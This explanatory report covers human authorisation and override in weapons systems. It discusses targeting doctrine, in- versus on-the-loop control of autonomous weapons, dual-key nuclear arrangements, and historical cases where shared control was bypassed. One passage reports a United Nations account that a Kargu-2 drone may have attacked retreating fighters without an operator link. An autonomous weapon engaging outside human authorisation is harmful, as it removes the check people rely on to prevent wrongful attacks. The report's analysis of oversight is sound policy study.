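# Human authorisation and override in AI-enabled weapons systems

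## What are an authorisation path and an override path?

Armed forces rarely let one person decide alone to use a weapon. A commander may have to approve the target, a controller on the ground may have to clear the aircraft to drop, and for some nuclear weapons two officers or two governments must agree. In AI-enabled weapons systems, software also takes part in this process. It picks objects out of sensor images, ranks them as possible targets or, in some weapons, chooses a target and attacks it. Authorisation is the decision, by someone with the authority to make it, that forces may use a weapon against a target or a class of targets. Release is the firing, dropping or launching of the weapon that follows, by a person or a machine.

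An authorisation path is the sequence of people and checks between the first sight of a target and weapon release. An override path is a route by which somebody can change what that sequence would otherwise produce, by halting an attack or letting one go ahead. To describe either path, one has to know who can approve an attack, who can refuse it, and what happens if nobody answers. The lack of an answer matters more once machines take part, because a machine that gets no reply must still wait, break off or fire.

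### One strike, from detection to damage assessment

Suppose an American surveillance aircraft detects a vehicle that might be a mobile missile launcher, which nobody had planned for. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a US manual on joint targeting, divides what follows into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The steps can overlap, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out most of them itself, with a much shorter approval process.

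In the find step, analysts decide whether the vehicle deserves a closer look. If they decide it does, that permits only further study. If they decide it does not, they discard it or add it to the no-strike list, the register of hospitals, schools and other things that forces must not attack. If they cannot tell what the vehicle is, it stays at this step and the sensors continue to observe it.

The fix step produces a precise location and a positive identification, which is based on observed characteristics such as the vehicle's appearance or electronic emissions. Staff also estimate how long the launcher will remain exposed, which determines how much time is available for the later steps. From then on, sensors have to keep the launcher in view. If they lose it, staff will probably have to repeat the fix step, and perhaps the find step as well.

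Permission to strike comes in the target step. Operations staff check the launcher against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may use force). They also choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and civilian property nearby. A failed check at any of these points can delay the strike. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Damage Estimate Methodology* (2015), an instruction since superseded, a casualty estimate above a set cut-off made the target "sensitive" and moved it into a separate review. Certain sensitive targets could need the approval of the Secretary of Defense and the President. But staff were not to treat the method as the only reason to delay fire on a lawful military target. A high estimate could therefore change who decided on the strike, but the analyst who produced it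 had no authority to decide.

The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected in Defense Daily that, with such a number, people at least have to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The level of command that approves a strike can also change. During the campaign against ISIS, the head of US Central Command originally had to decide how much risk to civilians a strike could carry, but the coalition later let the task force commander or his deputy decide, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*.

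In the manual, approval is an output of the target step and an input to the engage step, so the launcher does not fire if the person with authority never replies to the request.

After approval, the engaging crew must receive and understand the order, and identification continues during the attack in case something changes on the ground. When aircraft strike close to friendly troops, a controller gives the final permission. Under the strictest form of this control described in U.S. Marine Corps training material, the controller calls "cleared hot" only once he has seen the target himself, has determined from the aircraft's approach that the weapon will not hit friendly forces, and knows that the aircrew has seen the target or a mark on it.

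After an attack, analysts make a first estimate of the damage. The manual generally discourages recommending a second attack based on this estimate, but a confirmed miss, unlike a missing report, may justify one if the target is important enough and a weapon is available.

### Stopping, forcing and deciding in advance

A stop override blocks or aborts an engagement that someone has already authorised or that is already under way. It can still be used after a weapon is released. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their 2009 close air support manual, *JP 3-09.3*, they added a discussion of aborting after launch. If civilians walk into view while a guided weapon is in flight, and the weapon can still take a command, an operator may be able to divert it. The danger is that an operator stops an attack that should have gone ahead, such as one on an enemy launcher, which then survives and fires.

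A release override lets an engagement proceed despite a system's refusal or missing consent. For example, under the 2015 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the regional combatant commander or a representative ordinarily had to take a building off the no-strike list before anyone could approve a strike on it. Forces could skip that step if troops were taking fire from the building, or if intelligence confirmed that the enemy was using it for a military purpose and the strike could not wait. The Secretary of Defense could expressly limit this authority. The danger is that the intelligence is wrong and the unit has skipped the check that might have exposed the mistake.

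With an advance delegation, a commander consents beforehand to engagements in stated circumstances, so nobody has to ask at the time. Most planned air strikes work this way. The air tasking order is the schedule of missions for a period, usually a day. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, once the joint force commander has approved the planned missions on the order, the air component commander passes engagement authority to the crews who will fly them. Those crews remain bound by the rules of engagement and the order's special instructions. Unlike in the launcher case, a crew that hears nothing more carries on. Delegation lets crews strike targets that would be gone before a headquarters could answer a request. But because the crew does not have to ask, it may carry out a strike that the commander would have refused had he known what the crew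 now faces.

A stop override used wrongly prevents an attack that should have happened, while a release override used wrongly causes one that should not have. Advance delegation can also cause wrongful attacks, and a badly drawn delegation may repeat the mistake on every mission it covers. The categories overlap in places. The no-strike exception, for example, is a rule written in advance, but a person on the spot has to judge whether its conditions hold. Still, it is hard to judge the safety of a proposal to "add a human override" unless it specifies which kind.

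### In the loop and on the loop

The usual shorthand for human control over a machine is a loop, or decision cycle. A system with a human in the loop cannot engage until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop engages unless a person stops it. Human Rights Watch made much the same distinction in 2012 and added a third category, the human out of the loop, for robots that choose targets and use force without human input.

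The two main arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If an operator in the loop faints, the system cannot attack, whereas a system with an operator on the loop still can. The second arrangement is attractive because it is faster. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded the North American air defence organisation NORAD, told a Senate committee that some American systems had to move from "in" to "on" the loop so that decisions could keep pace with events.

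DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Department of Defense should stop using this shorthand, partly because a person's place depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, since the driver steers and switches the system on, but is on the loop, watching, if it covers only the management of speed and distance. DiNapoli sees the same problem with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside its fighters. A pilot would "call plays" and the aircraft would work out the rest. One could place that pilot in the loop or on it, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has counted a human who only gives the initial order as out of it. DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no standard for the quality of the human's involvement.

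Both complaints are fair. The one about quality has no easy fix, but treating the loop as a single engagement resolves the ambiguity. "In" and "on" then have definite meanings, because the question is whether this weapon can attack this target before a person approves. The terms become ambiguous again when people apply them to a whole operation or a product.

### The three classes in Directive 3000.09

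American policy uses different terms. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by who selects the target. The directive is now under revision on White House orders.

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
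- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.

Operator-supervised weapons are thus a subset of autonomous weapons, distinguished by a stop override that works in time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches them to the human on the loop, and semi-autonomous weapons to the human in the loop, but acknowledges that the match is rough. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritise the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact, provided the operator chooses the targets.

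Much then depends on what counts as selecting a target. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, and the operator's selection has begun to look like delegating the choice of targets in advance.

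### A drone that could engage by itself

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, show why hardware alone is not enough to classify a weapon. They can recognise and track targets, coordinate attacks as a swarm and, according to Just Security, carry out an entire mission themselves. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described tighter control, in which the operator must decide whether the drone attacks or aborts once it has identified a potential target. If that is right, users operate a drone capable of autonomous attack as a semi-autonomous weapon, through a combination of system design and operating procedure. The evidence is thin because it comes from an interview with the seller, and the arrangement could differ between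 customers.

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends partly on settings and orders, so its class can change even if its hardware doesn't. The Department of Defense partly anticipated this by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous when deciding whether senior officials must approve it. A weapon can therefore be classed as autonomous for approval while a unit is using it in semi-autonomous mode.

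STM, the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, maintains that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes. Even an outsider who fully understands the hardware cannot settle the disagreement without knowing the drone's settings and the orders given that day.

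### The two errors

Every design in this field trades the risk that a weapon releases without proper authority against the risk that it fails to release when someone with authority has properly ordered it. Each additional person who must approve a launch makes a rogue or mistaken one harder, but that person may be dead or out of radio contact when the order comes.

The Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off in its definition of failure. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the definition expressly rules out minimising risk by never engaging. Commanders decide how much risk is acceptable. In the targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell them to weigh possible harm to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of leaving an urgent target alone. The Joint Chiefs expect the acceptable risk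 to vary by operation. A commander in a major war may accept more risk to civilians to hit chemical or nuclear weapons quickly, while in a limited operation the risk of collateral damage may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

Both errors are different from hitting the wrong target. Officers can follow every step, obtain every approval and still destroy a house full of civilians because an analyst misread an image. In that case, the authorisation path worked in the narrow sense that the right people approved the strike.

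For a machine, the trade-off between preventing unauthorised attacks and completing authorised ones depends largely on what it does when it loses contact with its operator. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must either break off or get further input from an operator. That protects against unauthorised release, but an enemy who jams the link may save the target. Ukraine took a different approach in Operation Spiderweb, its drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones had onboard software that let them adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact. Jamming therefore could not save a bomber that an operator had already chosen, but the operator could not call off the drone after the signal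 was lost.

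## How does a dual-key arrangement work, and what does it guarantee?

A dual-key arrangement makes a rogue or mistaken release less likely by requiring separate consent from two holders, neither of whom can supply the other's. The holders may be two people, two levels of command or two governments, and the key may be a piece of metal, a code or an order sent through its own channel. A two-person rule is narrower, since it requires only that two qualified people be present and agree, usually within one organisation. A joint decision is a political promise that two governments will agree before use, with no physical lock to enforce it. The best documented examples of all three come from nuclear forces.

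### Two officers and a second crew

In the American Minuteman II system, two officers in a launch control centre could launch ten nuclear missiles, and the whole sequence took less than five minutes. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes the steps. An alarm sounded, followed by a coded launch command, which only the President could authorise. The officers checked that the message was genuine, unlocked a safe that held two launch keys, and put the keys into their consoles. The commander then called out codes to verify the message, the deputy repeated them, and both officers turned their keys at the same moment. The keyholes were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys at once.

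According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the US Air Force says the two-man rule is meant to stop a person alone with a nuclear weapon from mishandling it or doing anything unauthorised to it. The distance between the keys made the rule hard to evade. But the two officers still shared a room and a loudspeaker, and one might have persuaded the other to launch. The missiles therefore would not launch until a second launch centre or an airborne command centre concurred.

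*The myth of the big red button*, which Wiese wrote for the public affairs office of a missile wing in Wyoming, describes how crews launch the later Minuteman III. A code first enables the missile. A crew then turns a key and three other switches simultaneously to send one launch vote, and a launch requires votes from two separate crews. According to 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* (2016), one key turn can send a vote to any number of missiles in the squadron, so crews can vote on missiles besides their own.

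This design also prevents any single crew from vetoing a launch that the President has authorised. If one launch centre tries to inhibit the launch, several others can override it. If every crew on the ground were compromised, an aircraft could launch the missiles, provided the Air Force had set them to accept radio commands from the aircraft. The Air Force uses "positive control" to mean the ability to launch on the President's order whatever goes wrong, and "nuclear surety" to mean the ability to prevent a launch without that order. One of the Air Force officers Wiese interviewed claimed that the system has no single point of failure, but few outsiders can check this.

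The officers' consent also confirms only that the order is genuine, and nobody asks them whether the President is right to give it. The Air Force's Personnel Reliability Program, which monitors people with access to nuclear weapons, is meant to exclude anyone likely to launch without an order as well as anyone who might hesitate to turn a key when ordered.

### A code held higher up

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a unit from arming its weapon without the right code. The unit has the weapon but a higher headquarters holds the code, which divides consent between two levels of command.

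President Kennedy decided to install these locks across NATO in June 1962, after a congressional committee had criticised the weak custody of American weapons at allied bases. His memorandum, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (The White House, 1962), committed the government to buying suitable devices for all current and future nuclear weapons in NATO commands. The order covered American units as well as allied ones, so the locks were also a precaution against an American officer acting alone.

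A unit that receives the code together with an order to fire is supposed to obey, so a PAL protects the headquarters against the unit much more than it protects the unit against the headquarters. A PAL also depends on communications. If an attack destroys the headquarters before it sends the code, the unit cannot arm the weapon, even if the President wants it used. Once the unit has the code, the headquarters must again rely on orders and discipline.

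### Thor, with a key for each government

Thor was an American ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. The United States deployed 60 of them in Britain under an agreement of February 1958, and the last came off duty in August 1963. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reconstructs how the two countries shared control. The Royal Air Force (RAF) manned the missiles, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. Each launch required two physical keys, a British one to initiate the launch and an American one to arm the warhead.

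The orders also travelled separately, the American one from Strategic Air Command through the 7th Air Division to the squadron, and the British one from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. A forged or mistaken order in one chain would have reached only one of the two key-holders. The keys enforced a promise the two governments had made in the agreement, that launching would be "a matter for joint decision".

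A launch took 15 minutes and had five phases. The officers turned their keys only in the last phase, after authenticated launch codes had arrived. The crew could pause with eight minutes to go, when the missile was upright but unfuelled, or with two minutes to go, when it was fully fuelled. This let the RAF prepare a launch while the governments were still deciding.

Planners first meant to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have given the Americans a second barrier besides their key. But preparing a Thor would then have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at the Lakenheath air base and 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases, against 15 minutes for a missile with its warhead already attached. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the governments chose to attach the warheads. The American secretary of state,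 Christian Herter, had received an objection that it was hard to see how the United States kept exclusive custody of a warhead on another country's missile "when the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". The ally held the other key, so it could also claim exclusive custody.

The two vetoes were equal on paper, but the British one was stronger in practice. Only one American serviceman took part in launching a missile, so Twigge and Scott consider it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal. The American veto was less secure because the United States never installed PALs on Thor. The historians think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis, though they found no suggestion that any crew considered it. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American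 keyway. The US Air Force and Douglas, the manufacturer, immediately began fixing the problem on all the missiles.

Other NATO members shared nuclear weapons on a similar basis. Peter Blaker, a British defence minister, told the House of Commons in February 1983 that one country owned and operated the missile, aircraft or gun, while another owned and controlled the nuclear warhead (Hansard, 1983). British forces in Germany, for example, had their own Lance missiles and artillery but depended on American warheads. People called this "dual key", Blaker said, "although physical locking mechanisms are not necessarily involved". Without such locks, the second consent might amount to the custodians' agreement to hand over a warhead. That is still a real barrier, but it applies earlier than a key in a console and ends once the warhead is handed over.

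### The argument over cruise missiles

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II missiles in Western Europe unless arms talks made that unnecessary. Britain agreed to take 160 of the cruise missiles. The United States would own and operate them, and Britain would have no key.

Margaret Thatcher's government relied instead on an understanding that Attlee and Truman reached in 1951 and Churchill and Truman reaffirmed in January 1952. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, read it to the Commons in February 1983 (Hansard, *Cruise missiles*). Under its terms, the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments "in the light of circumstances at the time".

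In the debate that Blaker answered, William Rodgers, a former Labour defence spokesman who had supported the 1979 decision, wanted a dual key. Under his definition, no crew could launch a missile or arm a warhead without explicit decisions from both the President and the Prime Minister. Each leader would send that decision separately, and American and British personnel would both have to act on it at the firing system. David Penhaligon, a Liberal, argued that the Prime Minister needed a "physical 'No'" because a "maverick President" could physically fire the missiles whatever the British government did.

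The Labour MP Denzil Davies pointed out another problem, which was that the understanding referred to bases, whereas the new missiles could leave their bases by road and launch from elsewhere. The Thor agreement had referred to the decision to launch. Rodgers asked whether "the use of bases" included launching a missile and arming it. Blaker replied that no government since 1952 had been willing to go into such detail. A few weeks later, in the exchanges recorded in Hansard's *Cruise missiles*, Jack Straw asked whether a Prime Minister could say no just before firing. Heseltine answered that the Americans could not use the bases without the Prime Minister's agreement and therefore would not use them. This described what the Americans had agreed to, but did not address Straw and Penhaligon's worry that the Americans would be able to fire without the Prime Minister's agreement.

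David Owen, a former Labour minister, thought the Thor key had won Harold Macmillan's government the confidence of all parties and most of the public. The key was easy for people to understand. Time magazine described newspaper pictures of the keys hanging from an American major's neck and of the lock they fitted, with its switch marked "War and Peace", and said the pictures were meant to reassure.

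In public, the government's main objection was cost. Heseltine said in a Hansard written answer that a dual key could mean buying the missiles for many hundreds of millions of pounds and finding over 1,000 British service personnel to run them. He later put the cost of the whole force at about £1 billion over ten years. Ministers also said that every existing dual-key system depended on the host country owning the launcher, and that the 1952 understanding had satisfied governments of both parties for thirty years. Heseltine argued that consent to use the bases would come earlier than consent to fire, and so at a more important stage.

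The cost argument was weaker than it sounded, because the £1 billion was the price of owning a cruise missile force, and Rodgers proposed adding British consent to missiles that the Americans would still own. He suggested joint crews and a communications system under British control. Blaker admitted that the government had not discussed with Washington whether it would still have to buy the missiles. He said in another written answer in Hansard that the government had "considered and rejected" a dual key at the time of the NATO decision and was satisfied with what it had.

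Later that year another MP, Bryan Gould, wondered in an exchange in Hansard what Britain had to lose by asking. Ministers had already discussed this in secret on 8 March. The minutes, in the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), do not mention the cost of a dual key at all. The reasons they give are about the alliance:

- A dual-key system would deter the Soviet Union less than a single-key one. The missiles were in Europe partly to tie America's nuclear forces to Europe's defence, and a British request would suggest that the aim was now to restrain the United States.
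- If the Americans felt that Britain had lost confidence in them, they might become less cooperative, particularly over the Trident submarine missiles that Britain was buying.
- Italy would then press for a dual key as well. West Germany could not accept even an indirect share in control over missiles able to reach the Soviet Union, and it had agreed to take such weapons only if another European country took them on similar terms. A British key could therefore unravel the whole 1979 decision.

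Davies had publicly reproached Heseltine with the first point, asking whether British control over firing, if real, would not destroy the reason for having American missiles in Europe. It is a good question, because a veto that reassures the British public also gives Moscow some reason to hope that Britain will use it.

Ministers also doubted that a key would matter much. They thought it hardly conceivable that a President would ignore the understanding, and if he expected Britain to refuse, he had plenty of other weapons under sole American control. This argument is persuasive if the aim is to prevent an American nuclear attack altogether, but less so if a government wants to stop attacks from its own territory. As Davies said, Britain could expect massive retaliation for a missile fired from there.

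The ministers considered an arrangement between a promise and a dual key. RAF personnel would guard the missiles, and a separate British channel could carry the Prime Minister's assent to the base. An order to fire would not be valid until that assent arrived. This would have given Rodgers much of what he wanted without Britain buying any missiles. The ministers left the command and communication arrangements for further study.

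When the UK Cabinet committee met again on 28 March, the American negotiators still held that NATO's supreme commander in Europe should be able to move the missiles off their bases in an emergency without waiting for politicians, so that the missiles would survive an attack. The ministers agreed, and stated in the new text that the Prime Minister had already used her right of decision to give him this authority. This delegated the decision in advance, but only for moving the missiles, not for firing them. Heseltine proposed that the RAF officer with the missiles should report any such move to his own commanders at once, so that London could try to have the order changed, and that the Americans should not know of this instruction. The report would have given Britain early warning but no physical control over the missiles.

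The two governments updated their secret procedures that spring. In May, Thatcher told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard) that the arrangements would apply to cruise missiles "whether on or off bases". President Reagan said later that month that neither country would act independently and that this was "a sort of veto power". In *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*, Burr (2021) places the remark at an economic summit in Williamsburg. By December Thatcher (1983) was assuring an MP by letter that the arrangements were "tantamount to a veto" and that there was "no possibility" of a launch without the Prime Minister's agreement. The second claim goes too far because, although the understanding may have made such a launch very unlikely, Britain had no physical means to prevent one.

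### When two consents are really two

An arrangement can have two keys and still depend on one judgement. For the second consent to add protection, several conditions have to hold.

- The holders must be separate, and each must be able to refuse without the other's permission. A Minuteman commander was in charge of his deputy but could not turn the deputy's key for him.
- They need separate information. The two Minuteman officers heard the same message over the same loudspeakers, so a perfect forgery would have deceived both. Two officers who approve a strike on the strength of the same software's output have the same weakness.
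- They should answer to separate chains of command. If one superior can order both holders to consent, the superior is in effect the only holder. Thor met this condition because the last word on each key belonged to a different government. Minuteman does not meet it, since every crew answers to the President. Its keys protect against a rogue crew but not against a reckless President.
- Both consents must fall within a limited time window. Otherwise a consent given on Monday could combine with another given on Friday, when the first holder would have refused. Minuteman officers turn their keys together. In the cruise missile debate, by contrast, Straw was worried that Britain might agree to the use of a base and have no say later, at the moment of firing.
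- Neither holder may be able to hold both keys. Minuteman relied on 12 feet of floor for this. On Thor, the officer who leaned on the keyway showed that the American key could be in the right hands and still fail to protect the warhead.

Few arrangements fully meet all five conditions. Thor came close, but the two governments belonged to the same alliance and might well have relied on the same warning of a Soviet attack.

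### The arithmetic of joint consent

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the effect of this independence. Suppose that each holder, faced with a request they ought to refuse, wrongly consents with probability p = 0.01. If their mistakes are independent, both consent with probability p² = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 such requests, which is a hundredth of the error rate with one holder.

Now suppose that a tenth of each holder's wrong consents come from a cause that affects both at once, such as a false radar warning. Call that fraction b. The probability that both wrongly consent is then approximately

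bp + ((1 − b)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081.

That is about 0.0011, or once in 925 requests, eleven times the independent rate. An organisation that receives 100 improper requests a year would on average make one wrongful release about every nine years, rather than the one a century expected under independence.

Nearly all of the 0.0011 comes from the shared cause. Without the holders' independent mistakes, the rate would fall only to 0.001. A third mandatory holder would not help much either if all three believed the same false warning. With these numbers, if only about 1 per cent of wrong consents had a shared cause, the joint error rate would be double the rate for fully independent errors.

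A second holder also makes a proper release harder. Suppose each holder can be reached in time with probability 0.95, and always consents to a proper order. Both can be reached with probability 0.95² = 0.9025, so about one proper order in ten fails. One remedy is to appoint three holders and accept the consent of any two. The probability of reaching at least two is

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ = 0.993.

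Fewer than one proper order in a hundred now fails, but the independent error rate rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0003, because there are three pairs of holders who might both be wrong.

| Consent needed from | Proper order succeeds | Wrongful release, independent errors | Wrongful release, a tenth of errors shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both of two | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
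| Any two of three | 0.993 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| All of three | 0.86 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

The comparison changes in the last column, where a tenth of errors are shared. Moving from two holders to any two of three then raises the error rate only from 0.0011 to 0.0012, while making a proper order much more likely to get through. But anyone who wants fewer wrongful releases should look for holders with different sources of information before adding more of the same kind.

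Minuteman III uses a larger version of the two-of-three rule, with five launch centres in each squadron. If any two votes are enough, the same invented numbers give a 0.99997 chance of carrying out a proper order and an independent error rate of about 0.001. That error rate is ten times the rate for two holders, because five crews can form ten pairs. A wrongful launch would be harder in practice, since each crew has two officers and also needs valid codes.

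Shared causes can also affect whether anyone answers. The figure of 0.993 assumes that contact with each holder is lost independently, but a single attack could cut off all three. Military planners have tried to protect against this with alternatives that would not fail together. Bomber Command had backup communication routes to the Thor squadrons and a subordinate formation that could take over if its headquarters was destroyed. Minuteman has its airborne command post.

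### Agreement, error and refusal

A dual key that works as designed guarantees that no release happens unless both holders consent, but it doesn't guarantee that their decision is right. If British and American leaders had believed the same false warning in 1960, their officers could have turned both Thor keys on authentic orders, with every lock working. How far the second consent checks the decision itself depends on what its holder is supposed to judge. A British Prime Minister asked to approve a Thor launch could have considered whether the war was necessary, while a Minuteman officer only confirms that the order is real.

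A dual key also cannot guarantee that a weapon will fire when one holder thinks it must. American diplomats quoted by the National Security Archive thought Britain wanted understandings on nuclear use because it feared that the United States might drag it into a war Washington had started, or "might not come to its defense in time". A British key could have helped with the first fear but not the second, because a veto cannot make an ally fire. Britain kept its own nuclear weapons to address the second. Burr recounts that ministers agreed to buy Trident in 1982 and considered a force under "British national control" essential because nobody could foresee America's attitude to the defence of Europe over the next 30 or 40 years.

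## How has one party got round shared control under pressure?

Two keys protect against a wrongful release only while release requires asking each holder and getting their real consent. A bypass is any way, lawful or not, for one party to obtain release without the other's actual consent. One party could break a lock, but in the best documented cases officials used orders, agreements and habits that kept the formal control in place while removing much of its effect.

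### Custody on paper

American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons, even those meant for allied aircraft and missiles, until war broke out. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, suspected that this custody meant little. In November and December 1960, some of its members inspected NATO bases.

The inspectors came back worried about custody and communications. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, later told General Lyman Lemnitzer at a hearing that the United States had had "technical custody" of the weapons he saw, which he contrasted with the actual position, according to a transcript published by the National Security Archive. A declassified memorandum in the Archive's collection records the committee's long-standing worry that custody was "fictional" and its contention that NATO's arrangements in fact gave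 the allies joint possession and control. According to a 1965 newspaper article, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, the inspectors also found that the American commander in Paris relied on commercial telephone lines to control warheads assigned to units in Italy and elsewhere. If the lines failed, the American custodians at a base would have had to deal with the allied unit without orders.

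The pressure came from the prospect of a sudden Soviet advance. The same memorandum mentions the danger that conventional forces would overrun units at the border while they waited for NATO's supreme commander to permit the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Keeping weapons ready beside allied aircraft reduced that danger, but it also left fewer barriers to an ally using them on its own. American officials knew about these arrangements because they had helped to set them up, but Congress, which had written the custody rule, had to send people to find out. They found an opportunity to bypass shared control, but not evidence that an ally had ever tried to do so.

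The committee had already asked two scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to study whether electronic locks could help, and its report to President Kennedy recommended them. On 1 May 1962 officials briefed the committee at the White House about resuming the dispersal of weapons to allied units. The record, also in the National Security Archive, shows that Kennedy had attached conditions, including that installing permissive action links should have top priority, beginning with the Jupiter missile. His order covering all of NATO followed in June. By then, committee members considering a request for $23.3 million worried that the government was moving too fast and would fit the devices to every weapon before it had any experience of operating them.

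### Consent given years ahead

President Eisenhower faced a different problem, which was that a surprise attack might leave nobody in Washington able to give an order. In the mid-1950s he approved instructions that let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. He later approved broader instructions, in late 1959 according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). These covered cases such as a Soviet missile attack on the United States, or a sudden attack on major American forces in Europe, when there was no time or no way to reach the President.

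The censored texts show some of the limits on this delegation. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* lets the head of the bomber and missile force use the delegated authority only if a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred", prescribed procedures have authenticated it, and he cannot communicate with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* requires the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that they may be recalled before they reach their targets. The delegation therefore included a stop override, at least for weapons carried by aircraft, though missiles could not be recalled.

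Eisenhower had consented to being bypassed, but his instructions also affected allies. The Atlantic commander was to comply with "applicable international agreements or understandings, if any" when he fired from friendly territory. The British government therefore formally kept its part in the joint decision that Attlee and Churchill had negotiated, but an officer who had lost contact with Washington would have had to work out what Britain had been promised and whether he could still reach London to ask.

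According to the National Security Archive, American presidents saw a crisis overseas, such as one over Berlin, as one of the most likely causes of war with the Soviet Union. When they let generals fire nuclear weapons without asking, they hoped that detailed instructions would keep an attack on American forces abroad from automatically setting off a general nuclear war. The government has withheld the passages that define what commanders could do, so it is unclear whether the instructions were tight enough. The Archive raised the possibility of "holes" that gave commanders more freedom than Eisenhower intended.

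The public knew nothing of the arrangement for nearly forty years, and it is unclear whether the practice ended when it was disclosed. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that the documents suggest Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions in force, and that unnamed sources said in 1998 that parts of the practice survived. The White House would not comment.

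### A code that every crew knew

A launch code restrains a crew only if the crew does not know it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the code that enabled the missiles was eight zeros and that every crew knew it.

In January 2004 Blair asked Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed in the 1960s about the locks on Minuteman missiles. Blair's account, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), is subtitled "The Case of the Missing 'Permissive Action Links'". As the title and subtitle suggest, he thought civilian leaders had trusted a safeguard that did not exist. The subject had come up in government by August 1963, the date of a memorandum titled "Permissive Link for Minuteman" that is listed in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

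The US Air Force denied the claim, telling Congress in 2014 that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 technical manual gives all zeros as the setting under "normal conditions". Crews might have changed this setting before a launch, but the launch checklist had a step for turning the enabling switch and none for entering a code. The most damaging evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. It describes a programme to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them, which makes little sense unless the code had been there.

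Blair chose these documents to support his case, but they fit his account much better than the denial. They don't show who chose the zeros or why. The most likely reason is fear that a code held elsewhere would not arrive in time. Even on Blair's account, the zeros removed only the need for the higher headquarters' consent, and a launch still required two officers and a vote from a second launch centre.

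The change in 1977 followed Strategic Air Command's decision to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch, so that it could save money by using fewer crews. According to Blair, crews had already been napping for years, in breach of the two-person rule. Planners wanted a technical barrier to make up for the sleeping officer, so the new panels required a code that arrived only with the launch order.

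### Two keys over Bosnia

In Bosnia, two organisations with different aims shared control. The United Nations had a peacekeeping force there, UNPROFOR, whose tasks included deterring attacks on six "safe areas", among them Sarajevo and Srebrenica. NATO had the aircraft. Kofi Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping for much of the war, later investigated the failure as Secretary-General. In his *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), he accepted that the UN shared responsibility, though he was partly judging his own former department.

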